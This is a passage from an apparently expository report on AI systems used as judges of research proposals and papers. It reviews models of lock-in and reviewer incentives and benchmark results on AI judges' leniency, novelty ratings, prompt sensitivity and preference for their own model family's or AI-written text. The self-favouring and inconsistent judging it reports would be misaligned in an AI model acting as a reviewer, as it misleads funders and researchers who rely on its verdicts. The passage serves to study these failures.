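If the judge's taste is fixed, its favourite output eventually dominates, but if taste drifts and the model trains on no real data, almost any output can dominate, provided that it starts with a big enough lead in both the model's output and the users' preferences. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". In their CIFAR-10 experiment, users who initially preferred planes drove the share of planes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while users who initially preferred cats drove the model towards cats. When 90% of the training data was real, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

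This experiment is weaker evidence for drift than it seems. The simulated users began with a total preference for one class, and their taste moved by only 1% per round. A fixed preference for planes would probably have produced much the same result. Wei and colleagues report that the lock-in largely persisted when they changed the speed of the drift.

They also prove that with enough original data the system always reaches the same end point, wherever it starts. But the proof requires so much original data that, at the sharpness of preference used in the experiment, fewer than one in ten billion training items could be selected ones. The experiment was stable with one in ten. They acknowledge that their formula assumes the worst case, and it is too strict to help choose a mixture in practice.

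Their most practical finding is that the content of the original data matters as well as the amount. They wanted four of the ten image classes to keep at least 8% of the output each. Original data weighted towards those four classes achieved this while making up only a third of the training data, whereas an even mix of classes failed when it made up half. For research proposals, this suggests that a modest supply of deliberately unusual ideas might preserve more variety than a larger supply of typical ones.

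The judges in this work are simulated human users. An AI judge's taste would drift if developers retrained the judge on papers and reviews produced by the loop, as Ho and colleagues did with ICLR reviews, but it does not drift merely from reading many proposals.

### Lock-in without any initial bias

A group can also lock on to a wrong answer when nobody in it starts out biased. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and language models may do this by repeating each other's beliefs. In their mathematical model, a group of people estimates an unknown number. Each person keeps taking accurate but noisy measurements and also consults an AI. The AI has no information of its own. It combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result back to them.

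The mistake is double counting. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion. The AI then absorbs their increased confidence and sends it round again. Suppose there are $N-1$ people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. One trip round the loop multiplies the confidence by

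$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while the evidence from new measurements adds up at a steady rate, so the early errors outweigh everything that comes later and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1. With 20 researchers, weights of 0.3 give 1.8 and the group settles on a false answer, while weights of 0.2 give 0.8 and it doesn't.

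The people in this model keep taking good measurements, but they give them too little weight compared with a consensus that mostly repeats their own beliefs back to them. In research, running experiments isn't enough to prevent this if researchers trust an AI's summary of the field more than their own results.

The low threshold for large groups is somewhat misleading because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to trust each source less as the number of sources grows. They also list forces the model omits, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, but leave open how these would change the outcome. In their simulation, 100 language-model agents converged on a shared view, but the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority. In records of real ChatGPT use, they found sustained drops in the variety of users' messages after new versions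 came out, along with some increases.

### A game between authors and reviewers

In the models so far, selection is a fixed rule or a matter of taste. Liu and colleagues look at incentives instead. In their game, authors choose between exploratory research and research designed mainly to get accepted, while reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on surface signs of quality. Humans and AI systems can play either role and choose either strategy, so an AI reviewer isn't necessarily a superficial one.

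An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. In the main example, exploratory work costs 0.2 to produce and acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others, while superficial reviewers do the reverse. An author's expected payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost:

| Author's choice | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
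| Exploratory research | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |

Authors do better by exploring as long as fewer than 25% of reviews are superficial. Reviewers have their own tipping point, which depends on their workload. In the example, they do better by taking shortcuts once more than half of authors write acceptance-oriented papers.

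Both groups gradually switch to whatever pays better. If $x$ is the share of acceptance-oriented authors and $y$ the share of superficial reviews, then

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(-0.1 + 0.4y), \qquad \dot{y} = y(1-y)(-0.2 + 0.4x)$$

The last brackets contain the payoff advantages of acceptance-oriented work and of superficial review. The factors $x(1-x)$ and $y(1-y)$ make change slow when nearly everyone does the same thing.

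This system has two stable end points. In one, all authors explore and all reviewers check carefully. In the other, all authors write for acceptance and all reviewers take shortcuts. The system also has a balance point at $x = 0.5$, $y = 0.25$, but any small disturbance moves the community away from it. Where the community ends up depends on where it starts and on which group adapts faster. At the bad end point, nobody gains by changing alone, because an author who returns to exploration gets rejected more often and a reviewer who returns to careful checking does more work for no benefit.

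Both end points accept 65% of papers, so publication counts would not distinguish them. Liu and colleagues assume that an acceptance-oriented paper, once accepted, has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, which makes the total value at the bad end point 40% lower (0.39 against 0.65). They therefore assumed this loss rather than discovering it. If they had set the ratio at 1.2, the bad end point would have produced more value than the good one (0.78 against 0.65) without any change in behaviour.

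Faster writing alone can eliminate the good end point. If acceptance-oriented authors can write two papers in the time an explorer takes to write one, their payoff under fully careful review is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, against 0.45 for explorers. Writing for acceptance is then the best strategy whatever reviewers do. This part of the model bears most directly on AI, which makes papers faster to write.

In the original example, an outside body can guarantee recovery by carefully reviewing more than 75% of submissions, because authors then face superficial review less than 25% of the time. A large enough reward for careful reviewing also works. The reward can end once enough authors and reviewers have switched for the new habits to last without it.

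Liu and colleagues chose the payoffs for illustration and cite data only to motivate the model. To apply it to a real conference, they would need to know whether superficial review improves the relative prospects of acceptance-oriented work and whether busier reviewers check less. Busier reviewers could easily check more if AI tools reduce the work of checking. When Liu and colleagues removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers, both starting points they tested led to careful review.

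### What has to be true for the pool to narrow

A preference narrows the pool steadily only if it keeps favoring the same kind of proposal. Suppose the judge in the proposal example approves 30% of unconventional proposals and 50% of the rest in one round, then reverses those rates in the next. The unconventional share falls to 6.3% and then returns to 10%. If two judges with opposite preferences each handled half the proposals, their preferences would cancel out within a single round. Human reviewers protect against narrowing in this way only if their preferences differ.

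For the bias to grow, the generator also has to respond to selection. If it kept writing 10% unconventional proposals regardless of what was approved, the approved set would be 6.3% unconventional every time, which is unfair but doesn't get worse. Researchers who stubbornly pursue an idea therefore help keep the bias from growing.

Finally, external checks have to be weak, but even laboratory tests may not slow the decline in unconventional proposals. Suppose the funder tests every approved proposal in a laboratory, and the next pool copies only the ones that work. Since conventional and unconventional proposals are equally good, they pass at equal rates, and the unconventional share falls just as fast as without the tests. Unconventional proposals would have to succeed 1.67 times as often as conventional ones to hold their share at 10%.

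A check on the bias has to cover the rejected proposals. Funding a random sample of them would show that they are as good as the rest, but the funder would then have to act on that information. Random selection from the current pool only slows the narrowing, because the pool itself keeps shrinking towards the kinds of proposals the judge scores highly.

### Harmful narrowing and ordinary selection

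Narrowing isn't bad in itself, because science is supposed to drop ideas that don't work. If unconventional proposals really succeeded three-fifths as often as the others, the same fall from 10% to 0.9% would show a funder learning from experience. Ferbach and colleagues' result is good news when the reward is something people want more of, which is why their title refers to optimising human preferences.

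The equations are identical in both cases, so a fall in variety can't establish harm by itself. That requires a measure of merit that doesn't depend on the judge. One option is to compare the approved proposals after the work is done. If the judge held unconventional proposals to a higher standard, the approved ones should do better on average than the approved conventional ones. This comparison can mislead when one group is more variable than the other, so funding some rejected proposals is a cleaner test.

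Even a judge that scores every proposal correctly can narrow the pool too far. In the example of the company whose batteries fail in the cold, suppose there is a 50% chance that some additive can solve the problem and an independent 20% chance that the idea about the casing is right. Suppose also that either approach works whenever the idea behind it is right. With fifty additive proposals, there is a 50% chance that they all fail. A judge that compares proposals one at a time would be correct to rank a casing proposal below all fifty. But if the company swaps five of the additive proposals for casing ones, the chance that every proposal fails drops to 40%.

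## Tests of AI judges on research proposals

To screen research proposals, an AI judge must be able to tell good ones from bad ones before anyone does the work. In most tests so far, AI judges do this somewhat better than chance but worse than human experts. They approve most flawed designs by default, and when prompted to be strict, they reject most sound ones too. Their judgments of novelty are even less reliable. AI does much better when it can run experiments and learn from the results, but funders have to choose before there are any results.

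### Flawed designs that judges approve

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot a badly designed study. It started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and turned 1,099 of them back into proposals. One AI model extracted the hypothesis and the planned experiments from each paper, mostly in the original wording, and left out the results. Another model checked the extracted claims against the paper.

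ICLR reviewers give each paper a separate score for soundness. Ho and colleagues labelled a proposal sound if its paper averaged 3 or more, and flawed if it averaged 2 or less. They dropped the papers in between, along with those whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence. This left 641 sound proposals and 458 flawed ones, with none of the borderline cases a real funder would face.

Twelve models then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. On average they approved 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the flawed ones. Llama 3.3 70B approved 98% of the flawed proposals, the most of any model. GPT-5.4 approved the fewest, 35.4%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

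The ICLR reviewers behind these labels had read the results, so they may have given a sensible design a low soundness score because of what happened when the researchers carried it out. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. Measured against these verdicts, the models' average false-positive rate was 64.8%, almost the same as the 65.3% measured against the ICLR labels for the same proposals. So the reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't explain the models' leniency. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so there is no human error rate to compare with the models' rate.

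Ho and colleagues also tested some other explanations:

- Models might remember the papers. But on 2026 papers, with models whose training data ended earlier, the false-positive rate was 77%.
- Models might lack background knowledge. But a system that looked up related literature still approved about 66% of flawed proposals at its most balanced setting.
- Models might be too small. But in the one family they tested at several sizes, the biggest version approved more flawed proposals than the smallest.

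The models do detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the experiments with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models tend to miss subtler flaws, and the mismatched charging speeds in the battery example would probably be one. All the models tested now have successors, which may do better.

### Why a stricter prompt moves the error

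The natural response to a lenient judge is to tell it to be strict. Ho and colleagues tried this with a prompt that told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The average false-positive rate fell from 74.0% to 19.9%, but the models now approved only 36.2% of the sound proposals. For a pool of 50 sound and 50 flawed proposals, these averages work out as follows:

| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
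|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 46 | 18 |
| Flawed proposals approved | 37 | 10 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 59 | 58 |

The strict prompt changes which mistakes the judge makes and leaves their number almost the same. To see why, suppose that the judge's reading of a proposal amounts to a score $s$, and that it approves anything above a cut-off $c$. In an evenly mixed pool, the share of correct decisions is

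$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(s > c \mid \text{sound}) + P(s \le c \mid \text{flawed})\Big]$$

Raising $c$ increases the second term and decreases the first. If sound and flawed proposals get similar scores, the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. The judge improves only if something separates the two sets of scores, such as better knowledge of what makes a design fail, which an instruction to be strict doesn't supply.

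Changing the prompt can move a judge's cut-off a long way. GPT-5.4 was the best of the twelve judges under the standard prompt, but it rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict one.

A few models benefited, because their original cut-off for approval was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 went from rejecting 28% of flawed proposals to 72%, while approving 66% of sound ones. In a pool split equally between flawed and sound proposals, that raises its share of correct decisions from 63% to 69%. But no combination of model and prompt reached 70%, and a developer would have to test each model separately to find the prompt that suits it.

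Ho and colleagues didn't examine whether the sound proposals that strict judges rejected were the unusual ones, so their test can't show whether strictness narrows the range of research.

### Choosing the better proposal

Funders mostly have to rank proposals, because they can't afford to fund all the sound ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this skill on AI safety research, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

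Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first one, scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the worst agreed on about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. The confidence intervals extend roughly 10 points either way, so Fable 5 is only narrowly better than guessing and the order of the other models means very little.

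Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues suggest that when both proposals answered the same question, models favoured the one that seemed to answer it more directly, even though the instructions said not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt improved accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. A funding call also poses a question, so a model with this bias could favour applicants who follow the call closely over those who rethink it.

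Models were also sensitive to presentation. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

The human figure of 77% comes from pairs chosen for their clear differences. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They disagreed about how well techniques would work and how to weigh importance against novelty, and sometimes one of them had misread the proposal. TASTE therefore suggests that when experts see a clear difference between two proposals, most models can't tell which one the experts prefer, but it doesn't establish that AI is worse than an ordinary reviewer on an ordinary pair. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts could also be wrong.

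*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with a human panel as judges of 70 one-page proposals. Student teams wrote the proposals on 20 questions in machine learning and language processing. The models and the panel scored the proposals on the same five-point scale and ranked them within each question.

| Judge | Average distance from the panel's score | Rank correlation with the panel | Picked the panel's favourite |
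|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.61 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | 0.07 | 30% |

Qwen's scores were about as close to the panel's as a human reviewer's were, but its rankings were almost unrelated to the panel's. This can happen because a judge that scores everything near the average is rarely far off. A funder that checked only whether AI scores were close to human scores could adopt a judge that chooses almost at random. GPT-4.1 came closest to the panel overall, although it scored AI-assisted proposals higher than the others when the panel saw no difference between them.

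The comparison favors the human reviewers, because each reviewer's own scores are part of the panel average. The groups were also small, averaging three or four proposals per question, and they included each team's first draft and its revision. The differences between criteria may be more informative. The models came closest to the panel on detail and clarity, and most did worse on novelty and feasibility, which matter more in deciding whether to fund an unusual project.

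### Judging whether an idea is new

An AI judge might be expected to have an advantage in assessing novelty, because it has been trained on far more papers than any reviewer has read. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called RINoBench. It contains summaries of 1,381 research ideas from ICLR papers, each rated from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) using the scores of reviewers who largely agreed. Seven models rated 277 of these ideas, given the titles and abstracts of related papers.

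Schopf and Färber measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's ideas that a model finds with how often the model is right when it assigns that category. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 17.2 out of a possible 100 across the five categories. No model correctly identified any idea in the lowest category. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also identified none of the 34 highly novel ideas.

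Most ratings were 3 or 4, a clear case of rating compression. The models' ratings differed from the human ratings by about one point on average, and by 0.93 at best. Schopf and Färber find this somewhat encouraging, but the distribution of human ratings implies that giving every idea a 3, without reading it, would have produced an average error of only 0.86. The models did worse than that by this measure.

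The written explanations were much better than the scores. They covered most of the arguments the human reviewers had made and rarely invented facts. This makes poor scores harder to spot, because a programme officer who reads a well-argued review has little reason to doubt its score.

RINoBench used models from 2025 and earlier. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) tested some newer ones and found a different problem. The study paired each of a set of top-rated ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had praised as original with either a low-rated paper that reviewers had called unoriginal or an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from only the name of the research area. The judge had to pick the more novel idea in each pair.

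Small changes to the question had large effects. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another left out the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included an AI-generated idea, GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts under the two prompts 55.8% of the time, and its accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the shorter prompt, falling below 50% with ties counted as errors.

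Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the AI-generated idea was always the less novel one. To check this, they had a computer science professor judge 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were AI-generated, and the professor chose the human idea every time. The strongest AI judge had got most of these pairs wrong. The instability doesn't depend on that assumption, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

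One of the better judges was Claude Opus 4.6, which did fairly well with the standard prompt at deciding whether single ideas were novel. But a prompt that helped one model often hurt another, and a judge that looked steady on human ideas could become erratic on AI-generated ones. Most developers could easily miss this erratic behavior because they validate their judges on human papers.

Giving the judge access to the literature helped only some models, and by 16 points at most. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which retrieval had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had first rated an idea combining two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had. After retrieval returned separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Boudreau and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both defined novelty as a new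 combination of existing elements, so a judge that reasoned this way would mark down the work they counted as novel. Retrieval sometimes caused the opposite mistake too, and ten cases are too few to show which is more common.

### When the results come in

All the tests so far compare AI judges with people, but two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues show how wrong people can be. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), which involved more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, experts reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which was which, and rated the AI ideas as more novel but less feasible.

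In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, researchers carried out ideas from the first study, and the AI ideas lost their advantage, as Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste*. Human experts had overrated those ideas, so part of the difficulty is judging any proposal before the work is done. An AI judge trained to copy expert ratings could also learn to overrate the same ideas.

Bo Jiang's benchmark HindSight (2026) scores AI-generated ideas by outcomes. It matches them to later high-impact papers, measuring impact by citations and publication venue. This avoids relying on a reviewer's opinion of the idea, but an excellent idea that nobody else pursued would look like a failure. Citations also arrive late for the most novel papers, as Wang and colleagues found.

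Kanke took a more direct approach and had every proposal tried, including those ranked last. He gave six recent models seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors rated the results.

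The forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate. The rankings were less impressive, because a model's first choice was the auditors' favourite about as often as the experiment it had written down first, and the models tended to write down the obvious experiments first. The model's first choice was the favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick.

Kanke also asked the six models to judge the five plans, given only the plans and the paper. Non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper were the judges' top choice less often than if the judges had picked at random. These experiments were at least as likely as the rest to be sound, valuable and new. They were less likely to pass their thresholds, perhaps partly because the two models that proposed most of them also set stricter tests.

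This is the closest any of these tests comes to showing that judges pass over less obvious work that is just as good, which is the bias that would drive a closed loop. But AI models supplied all the labels, including which experiments were obvious, and two of the three auditors were also among the models tested. No humans ranked the same experiments, so people might have been just as cautious.

### Where AI does better than experts

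The strongest evidence in AI's favour comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested models on eight machine-learning problems with a budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip. The model under test designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to design the next one. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and budget.

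The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. The size of this lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which is a good reason not to treat older models' weak results as permanent.

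However, TasteVal covers only the parts of research taste that come after someone has chosen the problem. The models also got a reliable score after each experiment, an external check that corrects bad guesses within hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. A grant reviewer gets no such score and might wait years to learn whether a funded project worked.

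Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. Most used or combined known methods, some modified a known method, and none had a major component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't have one either, so this doesn't show that the models are less inventive than people. Tuning and combining known methods was evidently enough to do well on these problems.

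### Transformative proposals

None of these studies directly measures whether AI judges suppress transformative proposals. RINoBench comes closest because it includes highly novel ideas, but a paper that reviewers consider highly novel may still have no influence on later research. The models that failed to recognise those ideas as highly novel mostly gave ratings of 3 and 4, so a funder using them might still have approved many of the ideas.

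A direct test would be hard to run. It would need old proposals, including rejected ones, whose importance is now clear, and a judge with no information about how the research turned out. In 1980, for example, NIH reviewers rejected Mario Capecchi's plan for gene targeting, a way of altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells that later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. Gene targeting is now one of the most famous methods in biology, so a current model would identify it from the plan even with Capecchi's name removed. The test would require a model trained only on text from before the discovery, which would leave much less text to train on.

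The sample would also be skewed, since people remember Capecchi's proposal because he pursued the idea anyway and it worked. Funding a random sample of new applications that an AI judge ranks low would avoid both problems, but the results might take a decade or more.

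## Tests of whether AI judges favour AI-written work and share its errors

An AI judge that favours AI-written work or repeats the generator's mistakes can push a closed loop in one direction, whereas random mistakes add noise. Tests have found signs of both problems, but their size is still unclear, and the most alarming figures come from a simulation in which the AI-written papers reported invented results. Choosing a judge from a different company removes a modest bias towards the judge's own model family, but it seems to leave many of the preferences and errors that the judge and generator share.

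### A simulated conference

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference at which an AI reviewer chose between AI-written and human-written papers.

1. They collected 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten machine-learning topics.
2. A research agent took the keywords of each human paper and wrote a rival paper on the same subject. It searched the literature, generated ideas, picked one, planned the experiments and wrote everything up in ICLR's format. It didn't run the experiments. Because that would have taken too long, a model predicted the results instead.
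3. A review agent played every role in peer review. Three reviewers scored the paper from 1 to 10, read a reply from simulated authors and scored it again. An area chair, who sums up the reviews, then added a seventh score. Papers with an average of 6 or more got in.
4. A model revised the rejected papers in line with their reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in total.

DeepSeek models did both the writing and the reviewing. Li and colleagues first tested the review agent on 100 real ICLR submissions, half of which the conference had accepted. It predicted the decision correctly 73.7% of the time, so it was a reasonable judge of human papers.

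| First round | Human papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Won the pairing on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The acceptance rates make the difference look bigger than it is. The average scores are only 0.28 points apart, but the cut-off of 6 falls between them, so a small lead is enough to put many AI papers above it.

After two revisions, the AI reviewer had accepted all the AI papers, while about 5% of the human papers had still not been accepted after five. Li and colleagues argue that AI reviewers systematically undervalue these human papers. But the real ICLR reviewers scored them only about 5 out of 10, although ICLR accepted one.

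The average score of the rejected AI papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09 after their first revision. Some of this rise would probably have happened without any changes, because a paper just below the cut-off has often scored low by chance and tends to do better on a second reading. Scores from models that had played no part in rejecting the papers rose less, by 0.19 points for Qwen3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o, and did not rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Two of the researchers compared the versions and found that revision had improved fewer than half of the problems that rewriting could fix. An author who can easily resubmit to an inconsistent judge may therefore get a paper accepted partly through persistence.

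### What human readers made of the same papers

Li and colleagues also showed people the 15 pairs of papers in which the AI reviewer had most strongly favoured the AI paper. The 13 readers had graduate-level training in computer science, and three were co-authors of the study. Two readers judged each pair without being told which paper was AI-written. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

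With two readers per pair, that is 17 verdicts against 10, which could easily happen by chance if readers had no preference. So the check doesn't establish that people prefer the human papers, but it does suggest that they don't share the AI reviewer's preference, since a real difference in quality should have been easiest to see in these pairs. However, the reviewer's random errors are also likely to be largest where the gaps are widest, so readers might have agreed with it more often on the other 85 pairs.

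The simulation's main weakness is that its results were invented. Real experiments often give disappointing results, while a model that predicts results can produce whatever suits the paper. The AI papers may have scored higher because their findings looked cleaner, which would have little to do with who wrote them. The 78% acceptance rate is still worrying, because the reviewer approved most of a set of papers with fictional findings. Human reviewers might also have struggled to detect that the findings were fictional if they had only the text.

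A smaller test found a similar weakness in judging ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge that read only the final text preferred the untested version in ten of 26 pairs, though some of those rewrites might have worked. Access to related literature didn't prevent this.

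Sharma and colleagues report a contrary finding from real conferences, so the simulation's acceptance rates are not a forecast.

### Style and bad news

Li and colleagues suggest writing style as one explanation for the gap. The AI papers were shorter and used longer words and a more varied vocabulary, and these features correlated with higher scores across all 200 papers. This correlation is weak evidence because the AI papers scored higher as a group, so any feature typical of them would correlate with the score, whether or not it affected the reviewer.

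Li and colleagues also ran a better test, in which a model rephrased parts of the human papers while keeping the content. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase nearly as large as the gap between human and AI papers. But the rephrased papers may simply have been clearer, and they didn't ask human readers whether this was so.

Their other explanation is that AI reviewers penalise critical statements, such as discussions of bias, risk and failure. They counted words from a list of negative terms in each abstract. Using more of these words was associated with lower scores for human papers but higher scores for AI papers. The AI abstracts kept a positive tone however many negative words they used, so the reviewer may have penalised negative framing rather than the topic. If so, null results and failed replications would be at a disadvantage because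 they are hard to present positively.

But this evidence is only a rough correlation. The list includes "sparsity", "sensitivity" and "gap", which are ordinary machine learning terms.

### Judges from other companies

DeepSeek's models wrote the AI papers and may have favoured them for that reason. To check this, Li and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google review the papers on three of the ten topics.

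| Reviewer | Human papers | AI papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

All three models scored the AI papers higher, and the gap was wider for Google's model than for DeepSeek's own. Li and colleagues also used Alibaba's Qwen3 but give no figures for it in this comparison.

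Self-preference in the narrow sense, where a model favours its own text, can't explain this pattern. Either AI judges favour AI writing in general, or they responded to something else the AI papers had in common, such as results that were too good.

Earlier work had found both a preference for a model's own text and a preference for AI writing in general. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models could recognise their own text and tended to prefer it. Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between consumer products, academic papers and films, each described by either a person or a model. The models tended to choose the items that a model had described.

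### How to separate favouritism from quality

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own text because the text is better, not because the judge is biased. To test for bias, a researcher has to control for the quality of the text.

One approach keeps the ideas the same and changes only the writing. The study of physics proposals described in the first section did this, and AI reviewers still favoured the AI-written versions. Another approach uses tasks with checkable answers, so that a preference for a wrong answer can't count as good judgment.

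Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, took a third approach by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. Models from four freely available families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) each answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. Each judge was a different model from the one that had written its family's answers, so no judge assessed its own work.

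The average support that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $c$ is

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how well that family does with all the judges, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. The obvious test of bias asks whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. With four families, this gives

$$\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

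for family $f$, which mixes favouritism with quality. Awuni and colleagues instead ask whether a family gets more support from its own judge than from the other three. The quality term then cancels, leaving $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
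| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Comparing a judge's support for its own model's answers with its support for other models' answers can give a misleading measure of bias, because the answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other models' answers, but about half of that gap arose because Qwen's answers were better. The Yi judge supported Yi's answers about as much as other models' answers, which was generous because the other judges rated Yi's answers the worst.

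Awuni and colleagues found that on items where two human raters agreed, taking the raters' verdict into account didn't reduce the family effect.

Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, each word of an answer from a related model was about twice as predictable to the judge as each word of an answer from another family. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. They describe this as an association, not a cause. If judges reward predictable text, that would also count against unusual proposals, whoever wrote them.

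In the same data, the order of the answers had a larger effect than model family. Swapping two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders, which cancels a simple preference for the answer shown first but turns every reversed verdict into a tie.

This design can't detect a bias that all AI judges share. Every answer came from a model, so a general preference for AI writing would have helped them all, and a shared preference for one family's style would have counted as quality. To detect such a bias, researchers need an outside standard, such as human opinion or a checkable answer. The test also used older models answering chat prompts, so the 3 to 8 points may not apply to newer models reviewing research. A slightly newer model, GPT-4.1, did favour AI-assisted work in Chen and colleagues' comparison of student proposals.

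### An AI judge of AI reviews

King and Worthington's comparison of AI and human reviews raises the same question with newer models. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs, while three former journal editors, who judged ten pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. GPT-5.5 and the editors applied the same criteria, according to Times Higher Education.

The gap between the AI judge's 100% and the editors' 87% could appear even if the AI judge is unbiased. If each editor ruled on all ten pairs, 87% means 26 of 30 verdicts, so the gap is four verdicts. If the AI review was better in every pair, an unbiased judge that made no mistakes would choose it 100% of the time, and editors who made a mistake in about one of every eight verdicts would choose it about 87% of the time.

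The small gap also doesn't show that the AI judge was unbiased. A preference for AI style might have turned close calls into wins, and there are too few human verdicts to tell. The editors' verdicts do show that the AI reviews appealed to people as well, at least on these ten pairs.

The AI reviews may have appealed for the wrong reasons. In *The Machine Starts*, which draws partly on a critique he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write, Musgrave notes that neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 saw the papers under review. They could judge whether a criticism sounded thorough, but they had little way to know whether it was correct. He also objects that King and Worthington did not test whether the AI reviews won on form or substance. A model could, for example, rewrite the human reviews in its own style, without adding any points, to see how many pairs the AI reviews still won.

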